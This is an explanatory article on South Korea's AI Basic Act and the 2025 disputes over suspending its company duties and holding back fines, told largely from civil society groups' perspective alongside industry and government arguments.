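# Korean civil society's opposition to delaying the AI Basic Act in 2025

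## The AI Basic Act and the duties in dispute

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. Its full title is the Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of a Foundation for Trustworthiness, and some translators call it the AI Framework Act. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, making South Korea the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, with a comprehensive AI law. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act concerns support for the industry, such as research funding, training data, data centres and help for small firms. Articles 31 to 35 place duties on companies. During 2025 lawmakers proposed a bill to suspend those duties for three years, while the government planned to keep them but impose no fines for at least a year. Several civil society organisations, which had criticised the Act from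 the start for requiring too little of companies, opposed both proposals.

### How the Act passed

The Act had a failed predecessor, an AI bill that a subcommittee of the previous Assembly approved in February 2023. The bill rested on the principle "permit first, regulate later", and civil society groups objected. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) recounts the dispute from the critics' side. In August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission of Korea, a state body that advises government and parliament, recommended dropping the principle and adding human rights impact assessments. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry), which both promotes the AI industry and now enforces the Act, removed the "permit first" clause but changed little else. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

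Members of the new Assembly introduced AI bills, and its science committee merged 19 of them. The committee held a public hearing on 24 September 2024, and a subcommittee reviewed the bills in two meetings. On 26 November the committee approved the merged text unanimously, according to the law firm Yulchon's note *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and then withdrew it, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The judiciary committee cleared the AI bill on 17 December, and the full chamber passed it on 26 December by 260 votes out of 264.

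Chang Yeo-kyung, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, attributes the speed to industry lobbying. In an interview with Kim (2026), in *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The rights of the affected person"), Chang described the 19 bills as near copies of one another, spare versions in case one failed, and recalled the same pattern in an earlier fight over insurance law. The lists of high-risk uses in most of the bills do match almost word for word, though this does not prove who wrote them.

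The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, a year and a day before it took effect. The Act leaves many details to an enforcement decree, the government regulation that completes it. Choi explains in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the government was to use the year to finish the decree and the guidelines on which systems count as high-impact, and companies were to use it to prepare. On the day of the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) called this one-year interval a "grace period", a phrase officials later used for the separate plan to hold back fines.

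### What Articles 31 to 35 require

The duties fall on AI business operators, which are companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services using another developer's AI. Someone who only receives such a product or service is a "user" and has no duties under the Act.

Several of the duties apply only to high-impact AI. The definition, in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, sets two conditions. The system must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and it must operate in one of these areas:

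- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- provision of health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for services
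- assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school
- other areas that the government adds by decree

A program that ranks job applicants would normally meet both conditions. A program that recommends films meets neither.

Article 31, on transparency, requires operators whose products or services use high-impact or generative AI to tell users so in advance. Operators offering generative AI must also label its output as AI-generated. Users must be able to clearly recognise the label on sound, images or video that people could mistake for reality, though a work of art may carry it in a less intrusive form. The decree later allowed machine-readable marks, such as watermarks, for ordinary output but not for deepfakes.

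Article 32 covers the largest AI systems, as measured by the computation used to train them. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Science Ministry. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the decree set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Under the decree, the system must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect basic rights widely and significantly.

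Article 33 requires every operator to check in advance whether its AI is high-impact. An operator in doubt can ask the Science Ministry to confirm. The heavier duties in Article 34 apply only to high-impact AI, so an operator that wrongly decides its product is not high-impact may never carry them out.

Article 34 is the core of the regulation of high-impact AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* sets out its contents. The operator must:

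- run a risk management plan
- have a plan for explaining the system's results, as far as is technically possible, including the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data
- take measures to protect users
- keep the system under human supervision
- keep documents that show what it has done for safety and reliability
- do anything further that the National AI Committee, a body under the president, decides

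Under Article 35, operators must "endeavor" to assess in advance how a high-impact system will affect people's basic rights, but the assessment itself is not mandatory. The incentive to carry one out is commercial, since public bodies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed.

### Investigation, orders and fines

Article 40 lets the Science Ministry investigate when it finds or suspects certain breaches, or when someone reports one. Officials can demand documents and inspect premises. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. Article 43 sets the maximum fine at 30 million won, about US$21,000. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note on the Act's passage, lists which paragraphs each power covers. The ministry can fine only two breaches without first ordering the company to stop or correct them. One is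 a large foreign operator's failure to appoint a domestic agent when it has no Korean office, a duty under Article 36, which is not among the disputed articles.

| Duty | Investigation and corrective order | Fine of up to 30 million won |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users in advance about AI, Article 31(1) | Not listed | Directly |
| Labelling AI output and deepfakes, Article 31(2) and (3) | Yes | Only if the company ignores an order |
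| Managing and reporting the risks of the largest systems, Article 32(1) and (2) | Yes | Only if the company ignores an order |
| Checking whether AI is high-impact, Article 33 | Not listed | None |
| Safeguards for high-impact AI, Article 34(1) | Yes | Only if the company ignores an order |
| Impact assessment, Article 35 | Not listed | None |
| Appointing a domestic agent, Article 36(1) | Not listed | Directly |

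If a company sells software for screening job applicants and has arranged no human supervision of it, the ministry must investigate and issue an order before it can impose a fine, and the company pays nothing if it obeys. If the same company fails to tell its users that the software runs on AI, the ministry can fine it at once. The direct penalty thus applies to the duty that is cheapest to meet. Choi contrasts Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won with the European Union's, which reaches 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But an order to stop offering a product could cost a large company far more than the Korean fine, so the Act's effect on large companies depends a good deal on how readily the ministry investigates.

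### The organisations and their criticism

Four organisations signed a detailed joint opinion on the AI bills in October 2024, and they appear throughout the later dispute. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), founded in 1994, monitors the government, parliament and large companies. MINBYUN, or Lawyers for a Democratic Society, is an association of human rights lawyers whose digital information committee works on AI.

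The Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, founded in 1998, provides network services to other civil society groups and campaigns on privacy and data rights. Oh Byung-il, a founding member, has been its president since 2019, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Byoung-il Oh*. In late 2025 Oh was listed as head of the Digital Justice Network, which may be Jinbonet under a new name. The Institute for Digital Rights, which Jinbonet and other groups helped set up in 2015, concentrates on research, policy and public education, according to Chang's interview in Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026).

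None of the groups opposed having an AI law. Writing for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that supports Jinbonet's research, Oh said that Korean groups wanted one quickly because employers and public bodies were already using AI without any regulation. Oh's examples were recruitment software, whose bias applicants cannot detect, and police cameras meant to predict crime. But in their joint opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), MINBYUN, the Institute for Digital Rights, Jinbonet and PSPD saw no need to rush through a bill that would do little to control high-risk AI. They also drafted their own bill, which Kim Nam-geun, a Democratic Party member, introduced as a petition on 3 December 2024, the day martial law was declared. It had no effect on the text that passed.

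Civil society groups' first objection to the Act was that it bans no uses of AI. EU law bans some uses outright, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases from images scraped from the internet. The Korean government argued that no country outside the EU had such bans and that they could hold back industry. Others thought it was too early for bans. The groups replied that a company that has already built a product will resist a ban on it, and that letting firms develop what the state may later outlaw does not help the industry.

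The groups also found the high-impact category too narrow. Chang and colleagues list uses whose status the Act leaves unclear, including emotion recognition, biometric analysis outside criminal investigations, decisions by courts and prosecutors, and attempts to influence elections. Some of these could fall under the clause on judgments that affect a person's rights, and the government can add areas by decree. Either way, officials would decide, and the groups wanted the list in the statute.

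The groups complained that an operator of high-impact AI is fined only if it defies an order. This is true of the safeguards in Article 34, but not of the duty to notify users, which also applies to high-impact AI. In October 2024, the groups conceded that the duties in the bills were too vague for violations to be punished fairly, and they asked for more specific duties along with the penalties.

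Chang has pressed hardest on the Act's treatment of affected persons, people whose lives or rights are affected by an AI system they don't operate. The Act defines the term and includes among its basic principles a right to a meaningful explanation, within technical and reasonable limits. Affected persons can file complaints, but the Act provides no procedure for challenging a decision or obtaining redress. In their joint opinion, the groups had already asked whether a hospital would count as an operator or a user if it bought diagnostic software from a company that had adapted someone else's model. Chang told Kim that, by January 2026, the Science Ministry's draft rules had settled the question in the hospital's favour, so that responsibility stopped at the supplier and a misdiagnosed patient could not demand an explanation from the hospital. EU law places duties on the organisation that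 uses the system as well as on the supplier.

The fifth objection was to an exemption that appeared late in the process. Article 4(2) exempts AI used only for national defence or security from the entire Act. Chang and colleagues report that the National Intelligence Service asked for this. The government held that separate legislation should cover such systems, but there was no date for it. The groups wanted to keep these systems under the Act and allow special laws where necessary. They cited the intelligence service's record of political interference and the army's part in the martial law episode three weeks before the vote.

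They also wanted developers of general-purpose models to disclose their training data, impact assessments to be a firm duty, and an independent body to act as regulator instead of the Science Ministry. They credited the final text with some gains over the government's version: it defined affected persons, included pupil assessment, strengthened the labelling rules, and gave the ministry new power to investigate and issue orders.

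Some assessments from outside the campaign agree with parts of this. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article from the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, describes the Act as a mix of the European and American approaches that leans towards promoting industry. Future of Privacy Forum calls the obligations minimal for most operators. Industry saw the Act quite differently. Five days after the vote, the Korea Internet Corporations Association's research institute published "Promotion Laws That Block Industry", which argued that the Act could hinder the companies it was meant to help, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported that the power to investigate, which the civil society groups counted as a gain, had already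 drawn objections when the judiciary committee took up the bill.

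## The bill to suspend the duties for three years

Five weeks after the government promulgated the Act, industry asked parliament to delay its regulatory provisions. Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, testified at a hearing on AI policy held by the National Assembly's science committee on 25 February 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, he wanted the provisions that promote the industry to start first and the regulatory ones to follow in stages, with a grace period of about two to three years. He argued that Korea would be the first country to bring a general AI law fully into effect, and that enforcing the rules from the outset could burden the whole industry.

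Park Seong-ho also objected to the Science Ministry's power to visit a company and examine its books based on a complaint, because a competitor could file a false one. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor who heads the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, told the committee that the problem was uncertain terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". In March, 65 experts formed a committee to prepare amendments to the Act, with Choi chairing its general subcommittee, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*.

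### Hwang's bill

On 17 April 2025 a group of Democratic Party lawmakers led by Hwang Jung-a proposed the suspension bill. It would have delayed Articles 31 to 35 for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025) by MLex, a news service that covers regulation. The rest of the Act would have taken effect on 22 January 2026 as planned, and the five articles on 22 January 2029.

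Those articles contain nearly all the Act's requirements for companies, from labels on AI output to safeguards for high-impact AI. Most of the remaining provisions promote AI development. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the legal scholar Sangchul Park (2026) classifies Articles 13 to 26, 37 and 38 as support for research and industry, and another group as setting up bodies such as the presidential AI committee and the AI Safety Institute. All of these provisions would have taken effect on schedule, as would the Act's basic principles, including the affected person's right to an explanation. But the duty on operators to plan how they will explain their systems' results would not have taken effect until 2029.

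Large foreign operators would also still have had to appoint a domestic agent. The Science Ministry would have kept its Article 40 powers of investigation but would have had no breaches to investigate, because those powers cover only breaches of Articles 31, 32 and 34, whose duties would have been suspended.

The Assembly had passed the Act almost unanimously less than four months earlier. In *What brought South Korea AI law to brink of revision before implementation*, Yoo (2025) linked the change in attitude to resistance from business and to the snap presidential election of 3 June, when every party was courting voters. The Democratic Party held a majority in the Assembly and could have passed the bill alone.

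No other 2025 bill proposing a delay has been found, though the Assembly's register may contain some. In October, *Software trade group urges South Korea to delay AI law's regulatory provisions* (Yoo, 2025) mentioned "pending legislative efforts" to delay the rules, which could mean one bill or several.

### The case for suspension

Hwang argued that competition for leadership in AI was intensifying and that premature regulation could make Korea miss its "golden opportunity" to become a leading power. Around the time of the February hearing, the Science Ministry cited a survey from March 2024 that put Korean AI technology 1.3 years behind that of the United States, while Europe was 1.0 year behind and China 0.9. Regulation had not caused this gap, since Korea, the United States, China and the EU all had no general AI law in force at the time. But a country that is behind has more reason to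 fear any extra cost. Korea also has large domestic platforms to lose. Naver held about 63% of the Korean search market in 2025 and Google about 30%, according to estimates that Sangchul Park cites.

Other governments were also moving towards lighter rules. Canada's AI bill, from which Korea had taken the term "high-impact", lapsed in January 2025. The US state of Colorado postponed its AI law by five months. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, and the EU later adopted a postponement. A Korean company with duties from January 2026 would therefore bear costs that many of its rivals did not yet have. However, both postponements were much shorter than three years, and the European one did not affect the EU's bans on certain uses. The Korean Act has no such bans, so a suspension would have left fewer restrictions in force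 in Korea than in Europe.

The complaint about unclear duties was better founded. When Hwang introduced the bill, the Science Ministry had not yet published a draft of the enforcement decree. Park recounts that the ministry released a draft on 17 September 2025 and issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect. The guidelines came out the next day. In mid-2025, a company that wanted to know whether its product was high-impact could consult little more than the statute itself. The civil society groups had themselves conceded in October 2024 that the duties in the bills were too vague for violations to be punished fairly.

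This is a good argument for waiting until the rules are clear and then giving companies some months to adapt, but a weaker one for a three-year suspension, because postponing the duties does not clarify the definitions. Sangchul Park, who chaired a subcommittee that drafted amendments for the Korean Association for AI and Law, reports that the association's December 2025 proposal remained vague because its members could not agree.

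Small firms had the most trouble preparing. Like a large company, a start-up has to find out whether the rules apply to it, but it often has no lawyer on staff. Only 2% of 101 AI companies surveyed had prepared to comply, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*, which covered a round table that Hwang and the Startup Alliance held on 6 January 2026. The decree was still unfinished at that point, and some firms may have been waiting for it. The figure also does not measure how heavy the duties would have been, since the most demanding ones apply only to high-impact AI and the largest systems.

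The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group of mostly foreign companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, made the fullest case for suspension. In October 2025 it asked the Assembly to suspend companies' duties for a period after January 2026. According to *BSA Recommendations on Amending the Korea AI Basic Act* (2025), it also wanted the Act itself to define high-impact AI and to divide responsibility between developers and the companies that deploy their systems. The civil society groups had raised both issues a year earlier. They wanted the Act to cover more systems and more companies, but they agreed with BSA that these decisions should not be left to officials.

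By December the Science Ministry was planning to hold back fines instead of suspending the duties, and described the two as practically equivalent. BSA rejected the comparison in a submission to the ministry on 22 December. It argued that a company with a legal duty has to comply from the first day, whether or not it can be fined. It added that officials could still investigate and order corrections during a period without fines, which would take up the company's time, expose confidential information and harm its reputation. The consultation on the decree closed the same day, so companies had less than a month to adjust to rules that were not yet final. BSA asked for Articles 31 to 36 to be suspended, one more article than Hwang's bill covered.

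The difference matters most to companies as large as Microsoft, which have little to fear from the fines. But the submission also shows a weakness in Hwang's argument about national competition. A suspension would have relieved Microsoft and OpenAI of the duties in the Korean market just as much as Naver. It would have helped Korean firms in particular by sparing small ones a cost that large foreign companies can absorb more easily.

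### What the civil society groups said

No known statement by PSPD, MINBYUN, Jinbonet or the Institute for Digital Rights names the suspension bill. Park lists joint statements on the Act from 2023, 2024, September 2025 and January 2026. The September 2025 statement concerns the draft decree and guidelines. The list may be incomplete, and any of the groups could have commented on the bill separately. Their opposition to this bill is an inference from their general position on the Act.

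On 30 April 2025, 13 days after Hwang introduced the bill, 30 organisations held a press conference at PSPD's offices and presented 12 demands to the presidential candidates. All four groups signed the demands, along with the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, the teachers' union and several consumer, environmental and women's organisations. *시민사회, 21대 대통령선거 디지털·AI 시대 민주주의 정책 요구* (2025) ("Civil society's policy demands for democracy in the digital and AI age") gives the Act's starting date as 22 January 2026 and does not mention a proposal to change it.

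Several of the demands nevertheless conflicted with the bill. The organisations wanted more regulation of AI, enforced by bodies independent of the Science Ministry. They complained that the ministry's opposition had already delayed another regulator's guidelines on protecting users of AI services. They also called for an independent body to help people harmed by AI, compulsory human rights impact assessments when public bodies buy AI, and a legal ban on real-time biometric surveillance in public places. In support of the ban, they cited the martial law episode of December 2024, when troops had unrestricted access to local governments' camera networks and viewed footage of places including the Assembly Speaker's residence.

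The second intervention came after Lee Jae-myung, the Democratic Party's candidate, won the election. On 27 June PSPD, MINBYUN, Jinbonet and two other organisations criticised the new government for putting the promotion of AI first. They proposed measures on safety, unemployment, public authorities' use of AI, personal data, compensation for harm, and military AI. The summary in MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025) does not mention the suspension bill.

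Oh Byung-il's article for APC comes closest to a direct reply, though it appears to date from early 2025, before the bill. Oh describes the argument that Hwang would soon make, that AI adoption is at an early stage, so Korea should build up its companies first and regulate gradually. Oh answers that AI is already in use and doing harm. In response to the warning that Korea could miss a golden opportunity for industry, Oh says it could also miss one to establish rules for safe and trustworthy AI.

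### Whether AI already in use required the duties

Oh's factual claim is fairly well supported. Kim Ki-tae of the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, a state research body outside the campaign, wrote in September 2025 that AI was already used in Korea to identify households in crisis and in job placement. Oh describes recruitment software as widespread in both companies and public institutions. The evidence for the policing example is weaker. The police had reportedly finished developing and testing cameras meant to track people and predict crime, but this does not show that the cameras were in use. In schools, Oh worried about how much personal information AI textbooks collect, including records of what pupils study after class.

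It is less certain that Articles 31 to 35 would have protected the people in these examples. The operator of software that ranks job applicants would need human supervision and a plan for explaining results. But the notice that a system uses AI goes to the user, in this case the employer. Sangchul Park finds only one duty in the Act that protects affected persons as such, the impact assessment in Article 35, which is not mandatory. A suspension would have removed some indirect protection for applicants, but not a right to challenge a rejection, which the Act does not grant.

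The loss might have been even smaller for police cameras, because the draft decree let the head of the national police decide which systems fell under the Act's national security exemption, according to the December 2025 joint statement by Korean CSOs, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*. For textbooks, the Act covers the assessment of pupils, but the collection of their data falls mainly under privacy law.

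Supporters of delay could point to privacy law. Yang observes that the Personal Information Protection Act already gives people some rights of consent and information over AI. But Article 37-2, the provision Yang cites, applies to decisions that a system makes entirely by itself, so it would probably not cover an applicant whom a recruiter turns down after looking at an AI ranking.

The groups' own criticism of the Act complicated their case against suspending it. In their April demands they had repeated that the Act guarantees people harmed by AI neither an adequate explanation nor redress. If so, those people had less to lose from a suspension. The groups could answer that even weak duties are worth having. An operator that must supervise its system and keep documents on its safety creates evidence that an injured person, a journalist or a court might later use, and parliament can strengthen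 a duty more easily once companies are used to it. Under Hwang's bill, companies would not have started creating this evidence or getting used to the duties before 2029.

Oh's reply therefore refutes the claim that Korea could wait because little AI was in use. It does not address the complaint about unclear rules, but postponing the duties for perhaps a year after the final decree would have resolved most of that complaint.

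### The Human Rights Commission's opinion

The bill made little progress after the election. Hwang said that the Assembly was unlikely to review it soon because the new government had not yet settled the details of its AI policy, as Yoo reported on 9 June in *AI law revision may not proceed quickly* (2025).

The Human Rights Commission made the clearest objection on record. On 1 September 2025 it announced that it had sent the Speaker of the Assembly a resolution on the bill, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). The Commission argued that the provisions were necessary to make AI systems transparent, safe and reliable from planning through development and operation. On this view, a company that built a system during the suspension and added the safeguards in 2029 would be adding some of them too late for them to be most effective.

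The Commission asked the Assembly only for "careful consideration" and did not call for it to reject the bill. Park still reads the resolution as an objection to postponement, and thinks the Commission largely echoed the activist groups on the Act. The Commission's opinion did not bind the Assembly, which had not passed the bill when the duties took effect on 22 January 2026.

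## The plan to hold back fines

The grace period on fines began as a proposed change to the Act itself. Bae Kyung-hoon, the former head of LG's AI research institute and President Lee Jae-myung's nominee for science minister, had his confirmation hearing in the Assembly on 14 July 2025. *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision* (Yoo, 2025) reports that he told a lawmaker he supported revising the Act to suspend the provision on fines before it took effect. This change was narrower than the suspension bill, which had stalled in the Assembly, because it left the companies' duties unchanged.

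By September the plan to hold back fines no longer involved amending the Act. On 8 September the Science Ministry, now under Bae, presented a draft of the enforcement decree to the National AI Strategy Committee, the renamed presidential AI committee. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* that the government would enforce the Act from January 2026 without suspending any duties, but would hold back fines for a time. During this "guidance period" the ministry would respond to violations with corrective orders and advice, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The ministry had not yet decided how long the period would last.

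An amendment would have needed a vote in the Assembly and would have given companies a legal guarantee. A ministry can hold back fines without the Assembly's approval, and it can lengthen or shorten the period on its own.

The ministry published the draft decree with its notices and guidelines on 17 September and collected comments before opening the formal comment period. The official announcement, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says this period ran from 12 November to 22 December, which fits the 40 days mentioned in MLex's *South Korea publishes draft of AI law's decree for public comments* (2025). The civil society statement of 29 December instead gives 16 November as the opening date. The ministry also announced on 12 November that it would impose no fines for at least a year.

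### Suspending a fine and suspending a duty

In its September policy paper, the ministry wrote that the grace period would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium" (quoted in Min, 2025, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*). BSA's objection was legally correct, because a company that omits a safeguard acts lawfully if parliament has suspended the duty, but unlawfully if the ministry is only withholding the fine.

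Software that ranks job applicants normally counts as high-impact AI. Suppose that in March 2026 a Korean company is selling such software without having told the employers who buy it that it runs on AI, and without having arranged any human supervision.

| The company's failure | Act as written | Suspension bill | Grace period on fines, as planned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice to employers | Breach; the ministry can fine at once | No breach until 22 January 2029 | Breach; the ministry can only advise |
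| No human supervision | Breach; the ministry can investigate, issue an order, and fine the company if it disobeys | No breach until 22 January 2029 | Breach; the ministry can investigate and issue an order, but does not fine the company if it disobeys |

Under the suspension bill, the company would not have had to check whether its software was high-impact. Under the grace period, all its duties apply. Officials can still demand documents about the missing supervision and order the company to arrange it, but they have no such power over the missing notice, for which the fine is the only formal sanction. Holding back fines therefore weakens the duty to notify users more than it weakens the heavier duties.

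The draft decree also required operators of high-impact AI to post the main points of their safeguards on their websites, excluding trade secrets. These included the risk management plan, the plan for explaining results, and the name and contact details of the person supervising the system. A rejected applicant or a journalist could look for them without waiting for the ministry to act. Under the suspension bill, operators would not have had to publish any of this before 2029.

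The applicant could also complain to the ministry about the software company. Under the 2025 plan, the ministry could still investigate during the grace period. But BSA noted in its December submission that the draft decree let the ministry decline a complaint it judged improper, such as one made for private interest. The clause was perhaps meant for competitors with a grudge, but an official could also apply it to a rejected job applicant who wants to know the reason. When the grace period took effect in January 2026, it generally deferred investigations as well as fines, according to the US International Trade Administration, so it was closer to a suspension than the 2025 plan had been.

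### The government's and industry's reasons

The Ministry of Science and ICT wanted to ease the Act's introduction and give companies time to prepare. It promised expert advice on the Act's duties and a support centre to answer companies' questions. The centre would also collect complaints about the Act and its guidelines for use in later revisions. The ministry planned to seek funding to help companies pay for certification and impact assessments.

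The draft decree contained a good reason for some delay. The ministry would normally take 30 days to confirm whether a system was high-impact, and could extend this once by another 30. A company that applied on the day the Act took effect might have had to wait until late March for an answer. Until then, a company whose product did not use generative AI could not be sure that it had to notify its users, and a fine for failing to do so would have been hard to defend.

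But this reason covers about two months. It also matters little for the safeguards in Article 34, because a company could be fined over them only after disobeying an order. On those duties, a year without fines gave almost no benefit to a company willing to comply once officials had told it how.

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2026) reports that Startup Alliance, a start-up support organisation, conducted the survey in which only 2% of 101 AI companies had prepared for the Act. The survey also asked about their awareness of the Act. About half did not know what was in it. The rest of the unprepared companies knew about it but considered their response inadequate, according to *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), a Financial News editorial of 14 December.

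The results came out in December, so they cannot have prompted the plan, which the ministry announced in September. They support the promise of a help centre, since many founders evidently needed someone to explain the Act to them. They are weaker support for holding back the fines, because founders who have not read the Act have less reason to read it if they won't be fined for ignoring it.

Asia Business Daily reported more specific complaints from start-ups at Hwang's round table in January 2026. Jung Ji-eun, who runs the company KODIT, said that nobody could tell how much AI had to contribute to a work before the label was required. Jung also thought it excessive to hold AI companies responsible when their customers removed a watermark. Lee Ho-young of Toonsquare said that the boundaries between users, service providers and developers were unclear. Financial News warned that a uniform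 label would put people who had worked through the night on a piece in the same category as people who had merely typed a request. A year without fines would only give the ministry time to answer such questions.

Foreign companies also pressed the ministry. In spring 2025 its officials met representatives of OpenAI and Google, who asked for flexibility and wanted to know what "high-impact" meant, according to BizHankook's *The Reasons Behind Growing Criticism of the "Ambiguous" AI Framework Act*. In October the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US trade group, said it had serious concerns about the draft decree, including its rules on transparency and on which systems count as high-impact (CCIA, 2025). Yoo observed in September that by keeping the duties in force, the government left open the possibility of trade tensions with the United States.

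Advocates of delay could also point to Europe's change of course. Seungmin Helen Lee writes that Korea added the grace period in response to calls for postponement and to the EU's own delays. The dates only partly support the link to the EU, because the Science Ministry announced its plan two months before the European Commission formally proposed postponing the EU's high-risk rules. However, BizHankook had described Europe as moving towards deregulation as early as spring.

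The EU enacted its postponement in July 2026. Its duties for high-risk AI now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Hiring software falls under the earlier date. A company selling it in both Korea and the EU therefore had duties under the Korean Act more than 22 months before the corresponding EU duties begin.

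The EU postponed the duties themselves, so its measure resembles Hwang's suspension bill more than the grace period. In December 2025, BSA cited the Commission's proposal as a reason to suspend the Korean duties. The EU example supported the Science Ministry's case for giving companies more time, but it was also an argument for postponing rules that a government considers premature.

### What the groups said about the grace period

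The groups criticised the content of the decree far more than the grace period, and direct statements from them about the fines are scarce. *S. Korea* (Sangeun Lee, 2025), an English summary of an article in the business newspaper Hankyung, lists the postponed fines as the third of three disputed points about the draft decree. The article reports that civil society called the regulation "virtually non-existent". But the one campaigner it quotes, Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network, did not mention fines and complained instead that the Act bans no uses of AI.

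The civil society groups' objection to the grace period follows from their earlier demands. They had complained that an operator of high-impact AI could be fined only for defying an order, and during the grace period it would not be fined even for that. But they had also called for more specific duties, and the ministry could have used this to defend a pause until the decree had settled the details. Much therefore depended on whether the decree would specify the duties without narrowing them.

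### What the draft decree did to the duties

Before the ministry published a draft, the groups made a joint submission on 2 April 2025 asking for a wider definition of high-impact AI, more safeguards, and a place for their own nominees in the drafting, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). The ministry drew on a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts and held 74 meetings. An official said the aim was to include only "the minimum necessary regulations".

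The draft added no areas to the high-impact list. Sangeun Lee cites one example of what this left out, the robotic patrol dogs that Hyundai Steel put into its Dangjin plant in August 2025. Critics called them tools for watching the workers. Under the draft and its guidelines, surveillance technology that poses no direct danger to life or physical safety would generally not count as high-impact, so the robots' supplier would probably not need a risk management plan.

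The draft rules treated employers that use AI in hiring and banks that use it to assess loans as mere users, as they did hospitals. Kim, introducing the interview with Chang Yeo-kyung, calls this the Act's biggest problem. In the hiring example, the employer who acts on the ranking does not have to explain anything to the applicant, or even disclose that software produced the ranking. Applicants are also unlikely to suspect it. People tend to be less aware of AI in hiring, welfare and finance than of the chatbots they use themselves, according to Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*.

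Under a related clause in the draft, if a developer had carried out its duties for a high-impact system, a company offering a service built on that system also counted as having complied, unless it had significantly changed what the system did. The ministry wanted to spare companies from doing the same work twice. BSA asked the ministry to delete the clause, arguing that supervising a system and documenting its safety require knowledge of how people actually use it, which the developer does not have. BSA was writing about service companies and did not propose duties for hospitals or employers, but its reasoning applies to them at least as well, since a hospital knows more than any supplier about how its doctors use a diagnostic program.

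The groups also objected to the threshold of 10^26 operations for the largest systems, for which the ministry cited American practice, including a California law. The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth as high. According to the joint statement of 29 December, no system in Korea reached the Korean threshold. Article 32 would therefore have applied at first only to foreign developers, or to no one. BSA, by contrast, asked the ministry to stop relying on the amount of computation, arguing that it does not show how dangerous a model is. Companies can easily check whether a system reaches the ministry's threshold, but if the safety duty covers no Korean developer, the ministry gets no practice in supervising one.

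Some revisions favoured companies, but the labelling rule became stricter. The September draft let operators label AI output with a machine-readable mark alone. The November draft required them to also tell people at least once, in a form people can perceive, that AI had generated the output. BSA complained that this turned an alternative into a second duty.

Min, a privacy lawyer outside the campaign, judged the September draft even more harshly than the groups did. Min thought that the delayed fines and narrowed duties together left the Act "largely an empty shell", and that real oversight of AI would have to come from the Personal Information Protection Act and its enforcement agency. This goes a little far, because the ministry had not set the length of the grace period, which Min described as lasting several years, and the duty to publish safeguards had some force even without fines.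 But Min and the groups identified many of the same gaps.

### The Human Rights Commission's opinion and the December statement

The Human Rights Commission, which had urged caution over the suspension bill in September, issued its opinion on the draft decree on 21 December, the day before the comment period closed. The joint statement by the Korean CSOs lists eight recommendations from the opinion, several of which matched the groups' own demands. The Commission wanted the decree to spell out the high-impact areas and to include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which other countries prohibit. It also asked for protection for affected persons, such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants, and for a threshold of 10^25 operations.

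The Commission also recommended that operators keep their safety documents for ten years instead of five, and that they be required to cooperate, where the draft only asked them to try. Operators would reassess a system's impact before any significant change to its functions, and public bodies could demand the documents behind the assessment. The presidential committee would review decisions to exempt AI for defence or national security, which the draft left to the heads of the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the police. The Commission also wanted the committee to include human rights experts alongside those from industry and technology.

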